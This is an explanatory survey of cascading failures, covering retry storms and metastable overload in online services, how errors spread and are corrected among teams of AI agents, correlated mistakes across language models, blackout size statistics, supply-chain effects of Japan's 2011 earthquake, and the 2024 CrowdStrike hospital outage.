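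At Amazon, models with no more than three servers reproduced many real problems, and the researchers found these problems within hours instead of weeks. However, the models average over individual requests and become less accurate as retries increase. After the surge, the emulator's share of retries was 20% higher than the simulator's, and the researchers had not yet explained why. Isaacs and colleagues consider the results of little practical value until a stress test on the real service confirms them. The method requires someone who knows every timeout and queue limit, but the shoe seller does not know those of the stock company's service.

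### Proving that a system will recover

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is a symptom of a cycle between parts that would each settle down if left alone. For example, a server alone works through its queue, and a caller's software stops retrying once answers arrive. But when the two interact, retries lengthen the queue, which delays answers and causes more retries. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues call such a cycle a metastable fault and prove that, under their assumptions, a system without one cannot have a metastable failure. This extends the finding in *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) that these failures require a feedback loop.

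A system with such a cycle may still never fail, depending on the order in which it handles requests. If the server answers first-time requests before retries, new callers get their answers in time and have no reason to retry. The backlog then clears without the server rejecting any traffic. However, the server must be able to tell a retry from a new request, which in a service ecosystem probably means trusting callers to label their own retries.

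The researchers also studied an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager kept a minimum number of machines active. When a machine stopped sending regular signals, the manager put it to sleep and woke a replacement. After some machines crashed, the rest became so busy that they failed to send their signals. The manager put them to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake. With too few machines active, the replacements became overloaded too. The number of active machines kept rising and falling, even after the crashed ones were available again.

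Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that wakes the replacement first and delays the sleep command. The delay must be longer than the time a replacement takes to wake plus the time the manager waits for a signal. If these are 60 and 10 seconds, the manager must leave a silent machine running for more than 70 seconds. They proved that this manager always returns to the required number of machines after an adversary crashes machines for any limited period, provided the crashed machines become available again.

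The proof covers every crash pattern of that kind, including untested ones, and it holds even if the designer does not know that busy machines miss their signals. But it assumes that messages arrive, that the manager itself is not overloaded, that the estimated waking time is correct, and that overload ends as soon as enough machines are active. It also applies to a model of a few hundred lines, whereas real failures occur in programs with tens of thousands. Covering an adversary who can delay messages would require another proof.

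Sometimes the cycle includes something no designer considered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a case in which the air conditioning failed and a computer overheated. A safety program put the computer to sleep, and the program that distributes work treated it as idle and sent it more.

### What each remedy does to the neighbours

Engineers have several ways to weaken these loops, and all of them affect other services as well as the one that adopts them.

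A caller that uses backoff waits longer after each failed attempt, usually doubling the wait. This gives the overloaded service time to clear its queue, but the caller's own customers wait longer for an answer. If all callers wait the same length of time, though, their retries arrive together. Suppose the service in the first example goes down completely for 30 seconds, so that 21,000 requests fail. If callers resend them all within the next half minute, they add 700 requests a second to the normal 700, and the service is overloaded again. If callers add jitter, a random extra delay, and it spreads the retries over five minutes, they add only 70 requests a second. Backoff also delays retries without necessarily reducing their number. In a long overload where every request goes out twice, 700 new requests a second still become 1,400, however long the delay. Amazon therefore almost always limits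 the number of tries as well.

A retry budget limits a caller's retries by giving it a stock of tokens. Each retry uses one, and once the tokens run out the caller can retry only at a fixed slow rate. In 2016 Amazon added retry budgets to the software its customers use to call AWS, and AWS's *Retry behavior* lists a retry quota in the default settings. If retries can add at most 10% to traffic, the service in the example is stable up to 909 requests a second, so its load of 700 is safe. During a partial fault, however, some requests fail that would have succeeded on another try. Retries also still multiply across layers. If five layers each add 10%, the load rises by 61%, which lowers the limit to 621 requests a second and makes a load of 700 vulnerable again.

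In load shedding, the overloaded service rejects some requests so that it can answer the rest in time. Operators used it in more than half of the incidents in the survey. Deciding how much to reject is hard. In the retry example, accepting 600 customers a second instead of 700 still leaves 1,200 attempts, and recovery is certain only when the service accepts fewer than 500. Rejected requests become errors in the shops that sent them. If a shop's software retries at once, the overload returns, and if it switches to a rival stock company, the overload moves there. Choosing which requests to reject is also hard, because many systems have no clear order of importance, or have one that the business would not accept.

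A circuit breaker stops all calls from the caller to a service once too many fail. The shop's pages stay fast because they no longer wait for answers that won't come, and the failing service no longer has to handle the shop's calls. But if the breaker opens when a fifth of calls fail, a fault in a fifth of the stock company's machines cuts the shop off from all its stock data. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, circuit breakers also add a separate mode of behaviour that is hard to test and can considerably lengthen recovery, so Amazon prefers retry budgets.

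Spare capacity is the simplest remedy because it requires no changes from callers. To be stable at 700 requests a second when retries can double the load, the service needs to handle more than 1,400. This soon becomes unaffordable when the feedback is larger. For example, losing a cache that answers 99% of requests can multiply the load on the database by 100. Software that adds machines automatically may be too slow, and some services cannot grow that way. Extra machines may also send more work to the services they depend on. The AWS outage of December 2021 began when a planned expansion set off a surge of network traffic and then retries, and it lasted more than nine hours.

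The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because a caller that retries takes more of a server's time to improve its own chances. A caller that adopts backoff and budgets gives something up, and much of the benefit goes to everyone else who uses the same service. As in the earlier case of the hundred shops, one that keeps retrying aggressively gains at the others' expense. Default settings can help because most customers never change them. Amazon's 2016 change reached many independent callers without asking them to cooperate.

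### Error rates that reward more retries

Service owners may add retries even when they aren't competing with one another. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, a post on his personal blog, AWS engineer Marc Brooker points out that a team watching only its everyday error rate will see retries as an improvement. He warns that the same change can turn a small outage into a sudden retry storm.

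Suppose that calls to a service fail at random 1% of the time, so each retry has a 99% chance of success. As in the earlier example, the service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700.

| Tries allowed per request | Requests that fail in an ordinary week | Load below which the service is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 in a million | 1,000 a second |
| 2 | 100 in a million | 500 a second |
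| 3 | 1 in a million | 333 a second |

Each retry cuts the reported error rate by 99%. Allowing a second retry also makes the service vulnerable, though this would not show in an ordinary week. Brooker gives an argument without measurements, but it is consistent with the survey's finding that retries sustained more than half of the metastable failures.

Retries are still worth having, and a budget can keep most of their everyday benefit. In an ordinary week only 1% of requests need a second try, so a budget of 10% would almost never run out. The error rate would still fall to about 100 in a million, and the service would be stable up to 909 requests a second. The weekly error rate would be the same with or without the budget, so a team that judged its work by that number alone would have no reason to add one.

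## Experiments on how errors spread between AI agents

An error rate counts failed requests, so it does not include answers that arrive on time and in the right format but are wrong. AI agents can fail in this way without any sign of trouble. An agent here is a language model with a role, some instructions and sometimes tools such as a search engine. Agents pass work to one another as text. Software adds the first agent's answer to the second agent's context, which is everything a model reads before it writes, and the second agent builds on that answer.

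Teams of agents usually have one of three shapes. A chain might have a planner that writes requirements, an engineer that turns them into code and a reviewer that checks the result. In a star, a manager agent hands out tasks and collects the answers. In a mesh, all the agents read one shared conversation.

Suppose the shoe shop uses an agent to write its product pages, and the agent wrongly describes a boot as waterproof. The support assistant reads the page and repeats the claim to customers. The returns agent reads both and rejects a complaint about wet feet. If the first agent had crashed, the others would have received an error message that triggered retries or circuit breakers, but a fluent false sentence triggers neither. Correcting the product page doesn't remove the claim from what the other agents have already written.

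But an agent that receives a wrong statement can sometimes correct it, whereas a service that calls a crashed server cannot repair the server. If the assistant also reads the manufacturer's description, it may notice the mistake and give customers the right answer. Errors can therefore shrink as well as grow as they pass between agents.

### Errors that start with the manager

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six programs for connecting agents, two for each network shape, with teams of three or four. They put one plausible but outdated notice, about a data source that had moved, into the first agent's instructions and tracked which agents came to rely on it. Every agent did with five of the programs, and an average of 89% did with the sixth. Some teams included a reviewer, which made no difference.

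They then varied where the error started in the two star-shaped programs. The notice reached the whole team in both programs when the manager had it, but when a worker had it, the infection rate was only 15.9% in one and 9.7% in the other. Workers in a star receive one another's messages only through the manager, so a worker's error spreads to the others only if the manager adopts it. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this difference, since the manager and the workers could be copies of the same model.

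The complete spread is probably close to a worst case, because agents are built to follow their instructions. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues sent the error as an ordinary message, with 60 runs for each combination of program and type of task. Bare false claims rarely reached the finished product. The main exception was multi-step mathematics in one chain program, where 47% of runs ended with the error. Claims that fitted in with the surrounding work reached the finished product far more often.

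The team also counted the rounds of work that relied on an error before it was corrected. There was one such round when the correction came at step 2, and an average of 3.9 when it came at step 6. This count rises almost by definition with later correction, and it does not measure how much harder the correction was.

### A three-agent example

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula that resembles the epidemic models mentioned earlier:

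sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the error after round t, and δ is the probability that an agent drops the error in any one round. β is the probability that a message from an agent relying on the error passes the error to a reader. The product Π covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads, so the expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of them passes the error on.

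For five-agent teams in which everyone reads everyone, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 from 20 runs. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, read one another's messages, and only A starts with the error. After one round, B and C each have a 37% chance of relying on it. In the second round B reads both A and C, and the chance that at least one of them passes the error on is

1 − (1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37) = 0.448

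B's probability is then 0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.448, or about 64%.

| Round | A | B and C, each | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | 98% | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 75% |
| 3 | 95% | 81% | 86% |

If the agents formed a chain, so that B read only A and C read only B, C's probability after two rounds would be 14% instead of 64%.

The formula also has a critical point. When all agents read the same number of others, a rare error tends to grow if β times that number exceeds δ. In the example, 0.37 × 2 is 0.74, about thirty times δ. The researchers estimated these values by tracking a meaningless code word, so β measures how readily agents copy text and may differ for a claim they could check. The formula also treats each message as an independent chance to spread the error, although copies of one model probably tend to accept or reject the same claims.

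### Chains in which errors shrink

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied errors that the models made themselves. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 on how poorly the evidence supported it. The average score fell from 0.41 to 0.35 in the two-agent chains and from 0.42 to 0.27 in the three-agent chains.

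Agents reduced some errors and amplified others in the same chains. Of the claims the researchers tracked from one agent to the next, agents corrected 35%, weakened 19%, left 21% as wrong as before, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. They also damaged some true claims, and as a result factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains. A single agent with access to retrieved documents made more unsupported claims than the three-agent chain but was more accurate.

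The models always ran in the same order, which makes it hard to credit the chain for the whole improvement. GPT-5.3 wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the last answer might be better simply because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims. A further test with the three models in all six orders helps to separate the two explanations. GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it answered first, and chains that ended with it scored about 0.33, so it did better when it had other models' drafts to read. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored about 0.27. These figures suggest that the drafts account for somewhat more than half of the improvement, and the choice of final model for the rest. Jamshidi and colleagues also list chains of five and seven agents in their design but report no results for them.

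The agents probably responded differently to the outdated notice because they had no way to check it from their training, which could not have covered whether a particular data source had moved. Their training did include something about photosynthesis, so they could compare another agent's claim about it with what they had learned.

### Predicting a team's errors from its members

If agents respond to errors in regular ways, it might be possible to calculate what a team will do by measuring each agent separately. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried this with three Qwen models, six team designs and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an inserted error, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs. They then combined these measurements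 in the order the agents worked.

The predictions ranked the test conditions by fragility in nearly the right order. Their rank correlation with the measured results, where 1 means identical order, was between 0.83 and 0.85 for the three models. A direct method, which predicted the final change from the inserted error without looking at the agents in between, scored 0.36 to 0.58. The advantage was much smaller for the size of the change, where the predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the direct method. Across ten subjects, the rank correlation of the predictions ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

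This partly supports judging agents individually, but it depends on what the tests measure. An ordinary test gives an agent correct input and counts right answers. The largest Qwen model did best on that measure in every design, yet its teams lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy when all the agents received the same false input. Another model scored 38% in a mesh and 34% in a design with a feedback loop. With the same false input, the mesh fell to 8% and the feedback design only to 28%. Predicting such differences requires knowing how each agent responds to wrong input and which agents read which others' output.

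The method also helped to locate faults. When the researchers disabled one agent, the method identified it 77% of the time. Picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most was right only 43% of the time, partly because the fault also changed how later agents behaved. In another test, restoring one agent chosen by the method raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to a healthy team's 32%. But the method needs a healthy run of the same question for comparison, which the operator of a live service may not have.

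### When more links help

Agents also benefit from reading one another's output, because a group can outvote one agent's mistake. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) asked whether a network can have enough links to get this benefit but not so many that errors multiply.

Suppose each agent is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If their errors are independent, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours for the vote to be right 90% of the time. Suppose also that an agent with a false claim passes it along each link 0.12 times on average before someone corrects it, and that a receiver adopts it with probability q. An agent with k neighbours then infects 0.12 × k × q others on average, and this number must stay below one to keep the claim from spreading widely. If q is one third, it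 stays below one with up to 24 neighbours, so a network with 16 to 24 links per agent meets both requirements. If q is two thirds, 16 neighbours already give 1.28, so no network meets both.

The result changes if each agent can send only a fixed number of messages, divided among its neighbours. Each extra link then leaves fewer messages for the others, and the number of new infections no longer depends on the number of links. Removing links therefore helps only if extra links mean extra communication.

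The researchers tested the part of the argument about how errors spread, using six copies of grok-4.3 and 36 invented questions. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability, and one agent sent out a false report that the others saw as 80% reliable.

| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours convinced at once, on average (36 questions) | Other agents convinced in the end (12 questions) |
|---|---|---|
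| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The false report always convinced a third of the neighbours that saw it. This follows from the set-up, since two of the six agents had private sources less than 80% reliable and the model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions. Niu and colleagues therefore call this a test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how readily agents believe errors. The experiment measured only the harm done by links. The estimate of their benefit comes from the voting calculation, which assumes that the agents make independent mistakes.

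### Different models, same mistakes

That assumption is weak. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, giving a false input to one agent lowered a team's accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while giving the same false input to every agent lowered it by 16 to 27. Several agents can fail together because they receive the same input or because their models share a weakness.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer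 mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

The effect on a second opinion follows from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

probability that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. For two models of the same family, the researchers found a correlation of 0.36 using one way of reading the models' judgements, which raises the figure to 4.2%. The correlation across families was 0.26, which gives 3.3%. Keeping the same family but halving the second checker's error rate gives 2.9%, so in this example a more accurate second checker helps more than one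 from a different family. In the researchers' measurements, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the judgements, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

A second checker is still useful. When both checkers come from the same model family, the second catches 58% of the first's errors, though its owner would have expected 90%. The owner can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models about a statement and its opposite. If both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it is smaller, each has accepted something false. The test misses errors when both models accept the wrong statement and reject its opposite.

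Adding more AI judges soon stops helping when their votes are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. By the standard formula for correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and a hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

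A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have known which one to trust. A model's confidence may not help either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models and found wrong answers that the models shared and that each model repeated when asked again, although the study used only 46 questions.

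*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a comparison of 67 models, found that no model could answer some open-ended science questions correctly, which limits what any method of combining them can achieve. When the same questions were multiple choice, at least one model answered almost all of them correctly, perhaps because some model will guess right among a few options. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a group of models look more varied than it is in ordinary work.

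Shared judgements can also change the system-wide outcome even when each decision looks reasonable alone. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit, so the gap overstates the harm. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way has nowhere else to apply.

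### Checkers and sparser networks

All four 2026 experiments on agent teams were short, with a handful of agents and usually one question or small project. Researchers planted the errors in the main tests, except in the chains run by Jamshidi and colleagues. The models also become outdated quickly. One of the Qwen models dates from 2024, and Xie and colleagues do not name the model behind their agents. Newer models may catch more errors, but they may also share more of them, so the percentages could rise or fall. The difference between the effects of a manager's error and a worker's is likely to last longer, because it depends on which agents read which other agents' output.

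The same researchers built a checker that sits between agents. It splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and returns contradicted ones to the sender to rewrite. In runs with planted errors, only 32% of teams delivered a usable, error-free product when each agent just reviewed its own messages. With the lightest version of the checker, 88% did, while processing 1.7 times as much text per successful run. A version that detected errors but didn't block them barely helped.

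Another guard in the comparison blocked whole messages. It kept the error out of 79% of the finished products, but it was a poor fix for the team because only 11% of runs produced something both usable and error-free.

Even the better checker may only have delayed some errors. In one star-shaped team, it cut the estimated β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the error reached 18% of the agents instead of 80%. But the estimated δ was zero, so agents hardly ever dropped an error once they had adopted it. Under the formula, the error would keep spreading slowly and could reach more agents in a longer task.

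Fewer links can also help. Niu and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and colleagues in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors and still passed on useful information. The star is one such network. It contains a worker's error but spreads the manager's error to every agent, which suggests checking the manager most carefully. When Xie and colleagues fully verified only the doubtful claims that came from managers and other central agents, 91% of runs succeeded, compared with 93% when they verified all doubtful claims. The selective checks used about half as much text per successful run.

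## What records of many failures show

Small experiments can isolate one cause of a spreading failure, but they cannot show how often failures spread through real power grids, economies and hospitals. To study that, researchers count failures over many years or trace one disaster through thousands of organisations.

### Blackouts of every size

US rules require power companies to report any disturbance that cuts off more than 300 megawatts of demand, roughly the average use of 90,000 customers. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analyses 22 years of North American reports, from 1984 to 2006. To make the results easier to picture, it describes 1,000 typical blackouts on the western grid, about 200 years' worth.

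| Size of blackout | Number in 1,000 | Number if the decline were exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 MW | 441 | 441 |
| Over 1,000 MW | 243 | 243 |
| Over 5,000 MW | 45 | 2 |
| Over 10,000 MW | 18 | 0.005 |

The last column assumes that blackouts keep getting rarer with size at the rate seen between 500 and 1,000 MW. Independent faults would produce roughly this pattern, because a larger blackout would need more faults to coincide. At that rate, the western grid would lose more than 10,000 MW about once in 40,000 years, but the record suggests once in 11 years.

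The sizes of the larger blackouts approximately follow a power law:

P(size > x) ∝ x⁻ᵅ

Estimates of α range from about 0.8 to 1.2, depending on the region and the method. If α is 1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found a similar pattern after adjusting the same records for growth in demand, and an exponential curve fitted far worse. The pattern also appears on smaller scales, in groups of power lines that fail within the same minute (*The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, 2024) and in outages in a local network (*Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, 2026).

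These records rule out independent faults as the main explanation, but they do not prove that cascades are the cause. Hines and colleagues report that the largest blackouts tend to come from either cascades or extreme weather, and a hurricane that knocks down hundreds of lines is a single cause shared by all those failures. They wanted to test whether cascades caused at least half of the large blackouts, but the reports were not detailed enough. Many record that lightning started a blackout but not what happened next.

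### Which blackouts do the most harm

Carreras and colleagues also compared the total harm from medium blackouts (100 to 1,000 MW) on the western grid with that from larger ones. If a blackout's harm is proportional to the power lost, the larger ones do nearly three times as much harm in total, although they are only about a quarter of the blackouts over 100 MW. If harm is proportional to the power lost raised to the exponent 1.5, they do about twelve times as much.

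The higher exponent comes from an estimate that larger blackouts last longer. Hines and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and duration in the same records, though they warn that the reports describe durations poorly. The large blackouts do more harm under either assumption, so the disagreement affects only how much more. The ratios also depend on the largest blackout included. The biggest western blackout in the data was about 30,000 MW, a fifth of what the whole grid supplies. When Carreras and colleagues added one hypothetical blackout of the entire grid, the two ratios rose to about 5 and 55.

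Averages are unreliable because a few events dominate the total. The western grid has about five blackouts over 100 MW a year, and their long-run average size is about 1,500 MW. A single year's average falls within 500 MW of the long-run average only 15% of the time, and even a ten-year average is that close only about half the time. A regulator who compared average blackout size in the decades before and after a reform could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the reform. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) adds that the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet.

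Large blackouts account for a small share of customer interruptions. Hines and colleagues estimate that the reported disturbances make up about 4% of all those in the United States. Most interruptions are small and local, and a utility can reduce many of them by studying its own lines and transformers.

### Do the records show a trend?

Hines and colleagues found that the median number of blackouts affecting at least 50,000 customers rose from 11.5 a year before 1998 to 23.5 afterwards, although they had expected two decades of better control equipment to make large blackouts rarer. Much of the increase was among the smaller of these blackouts, which utilities may have reported more often. The researchers then counted only blackouts over 300 MW, adjusted for growth in demand, and left out those caused by hurricanes, ice storms and other extreme natural events. They concluded that the evidence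 was enough to reject a fall in frequency but not to establish a rise. The data have gaps, including most of 1998.

*Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) reports that US outages from storms and natural disasters rose sharply between 2015 and 2023, peaking in 2021. Part of the rise could reflect record-keeping, because the analysis did not merge records of the same event. More storm damage would also not show that grids had become more prone to cascades.

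The timing of blackouts helps test the model, described earlier, in which small blackouts prompt upgrades that keep the load down. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) found that 15 years of blackouts resembled the output of a sandpile model. If past blackouts affect later ones, the record should also have some memory. On a scale where 0.5 means no memory, the eastern grid scores about 0.6 in the 22-year record, and the western grid scores between 0.46 and 0.53. This is weak support for the model in the east and almost none in the west. Other processes can also produce a power law.

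Weron and Simonsen disputed the model in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* because the times between blackouts did not fit it. Carreras and colleagues replied that these times fit random triggers whose frequency changes slowly, and that the timing of triggers does not indicate how far a failure spreads once it has started. The reply answers the objection but does not show that preventing small blackouts causes large ones. Showing that would require comparing grids whose operators followed different policies.

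### An earthquake's path through supply chains

Supply chains are closer than power grids to a service ecosystem with no designer, because firms choose their own suppliers and rarely know who supplies those suppliers. In March 2011 an earthquake, a tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident devastated part of north-eastern Japan. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points. If the effects had been confined to those prefectures, national growth would have fallen by about 0.1 points, but it fell by about 0.4.

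Other events could explain some of that gap, so Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, looked for the missing losses firm by firm. They mapped the links among several hundred thousand firms, using the suppliers and customers that firms had named to a credit-reporting agency. They then counted how many links separated each firm from the disaster area. Leaving out all firms based in the four prefectures, they compared sales growth in the following year between closer firms and those at least five links away.

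| Links from the disaster area | Customers' growth, percentage points | Suppliers' growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| 2 | −2.8 | −2.1 |
| 4 | −2.1 | −1.0 |

Customers lost sales because they could not get parts, and suppliers lost sales because their buyers had stopped ordering. In the year before the earthquake, the same groups had grown at about the same rate as the comparison firms.

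Power shortages could have produced a similar pattern, since firms that traded with the disaster area were often near it. But the west had no shortage, because Japan's grid runs at 50 hertz in the east and 60 in the west, and little power can cross between them. Western firms linked to the disaster area still lost sales. When the researchers shuffled the links at random, while keeping each firm's number of customers the same, the effect almost disappeared. Among firms with only one plant, direct customers and suppliers each lost 2.3 points. The larger figures for all firms may therefore include some damage to plants inside the disaster area owned by firms based elsewhere.

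These tests indicate that a cascade is much more likely than a common cause, and few other records allow such tests. But the comparison shows only how firms did relative to one another. If some distant firms won orders from damaged rivals, the gap overstates the country's loss.

Carvalho and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points. The estimated loss was only 0.21 points if no firms inside the disaster area traded with firms outside it, so those links more than doubled the damage. The result depends on how easily firms in the model can replace one input with another. The data also show which firms traded with each other but not how much, so a supplier of paper clips counts the same as a supplier of engines.

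How easily customers can replace a supplier matters in other disasters too. Carvalho and colleagues cite Barrot and Sauvagnat, who studied natural disasters in the United States and found that damage to one supplier also hurt other firms that sold to the same customers. This happened only when the damaged supplier made specialised inputs that the customers could not easily buy elsewhere.

### What industry averages hide

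Tax records give a more detailed map of an economy than credit reports because they include the size of payments. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used value-added tax data to reconstruct the links among 91,595 Hungarian firms in 2017. They simulated the failure of each firm in turn. In the simulation, a firm whose supplier fails must cut production if the input is essential, which affects its own customers and other suppliers in the same way.

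For 99.8% of the firms, failure affected less than 1% of the country's output, but the failure of any one of 32 firms could affect about 23% of it. About two thirds of those 32 depended on one another so closely that if one failed, the rest did too. The others supplied that group, so the loss was nearly the same whichever of the 32 failed.

Some of the 32 firms were large and some were small. Under Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, the effect of a firm's trouble on total output in an efficient economy is proportional to its sales. Simulated impact did rise with size for most of the Hungarian firms, but not for the few that had the largest impact. A government that protected only its largest companies would therefore have left some of the critical ones exposed.

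The 23% depends heavily on which inputs the model treats as essential. The main version assumes that manufacturers and other physical producers cannot do without physical inputs but can manage for a while without services such as consulting. If every input is essential, the most dangerous firms affect about 42% of output. If firms can replace any input with another, the group of very dangerous firms disappears. The model also assumes that nobody replaces the failed firm, which may be true for a few weeks but not for years. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) notes that in 2017 firms had to report only payments with more than about $3,500 in tax, so the data could omit a cheap but essential component.

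Governments usually have tables of how much each industry buys from every other, but no record of which firms supply which. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, measured what these tables leave out. Suppose two equal firms make all of a country's cardboard boxes, one selling only to shoemakers and the other only to bakeries. If the first burns down, shoemakers lose all their boxes and bakeries lose none, but a prediction based on industry tables would have each losing half. In Hungary, two firms in the same industry overlap by an average of only 23.5% in the industries they buy from and 19.3% in those they sell to.

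The researchers used employment records to estimate how far each of 243,399 firms had cut production early in the COVID-19 pandemic, then simulated how the cuts spread. The estimated loss of output was 11.5% with the firm-level map and 9.6% with the industry table. They repeated the simulation with 1,000 shocks that were the same size for each industry but struck different firms. The industry table gave 9.6% every time, whereas losses on the firm-level map ranged from 10.5% to 15.3%. The table understated the loss by about 19% on average and by 37% in the worst case. Its estimates for individual industries were sometimes far too low and sometimes far too high.

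Industry tables also understated the loss under two very different sets of economic assumptions, so the finding does not depend on one model. But all these figures compare one simulation with another. Hungary's GDP fell by 14.2% in the second quarter of 2020, which makes losses of this size plausible but cannot show which map is more accurate. GDP also differs from total output.

### One update and 759 hospitals

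Each customer in that example gets its boxes from one supplier, whereas a software supplier can have millions of customers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and staff had to repair each affected machine by hand. Nobody keeps a central record of whether hospital computer systems are working, but a research team at the University of California, San Diego, was already scanning hospital networks from outside to detect ransomware attacks.

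In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used these scans to look for disruptions at 2,232 US hospitals. One method counted how many of a hospital's internet addresses responded and flagged unusual drops. The other checked whether the connection points for electronic health records were working. Together they found disruptions at 759 hospitals, or 34%. Only 93 of these showed up in both methods, which suggests that each missed many disruptions.

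The timing makes the CrowdStrike update by far the most likely cause. Health-record connections failed about 6 times a day in the two weeks before the update, 128 times on the day, and about 10 times a day afterwards. The researchers report no such comparison for the other method, so some of the disruptions it found may have had unrelated causes.

The study also classified 1,098 of the affected services by function. About 22% dealt directly with patient care, such as access to scans or fetal monitoring. More than half were irrelevant to patients or impossible to identify. Most of the disruptions found through internet addresses ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days. The study did not measure harm to patients, and a service that appeared to be down from outside the hospital might still have worked inside it.

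Every hospital in the study used Epic's record-keeping software, so the 34% may not apply to other hospitals. Services hosted in the cloud or behind firewalls were also harder to observe. The number of disrupted hospitals nationwide was probably higher than 759 because the study covered only some of the country's hospitals.

The update was mainly a common cause, because crashed computers in one hospital did not crash those in another. But some of the damage may have cascaded. Several large laboratory companies had delays that day, so a hospital whose own computers were fine could still have waited for test results. A scan from outside cannot distinguish common-cause failures from cascading ones. The difference matters because changing its own security software would protect a hospital only from the first kind.

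### Surveys and lists of outages in 2026

Most evidence on recent cloud outages comes from surveys and journalists' lists. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites a survey by the research firm Uptime Institute in which 57% of operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000. This figure covers only outages that operators considered major, so it does not show how often they happen. The article also cites a New Relic report that puts the average cost of high-impact outages at $1.85 million an hour. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites a Splunk report that puts the cost of downtime at about $900,000 an hour, roughly half as much.

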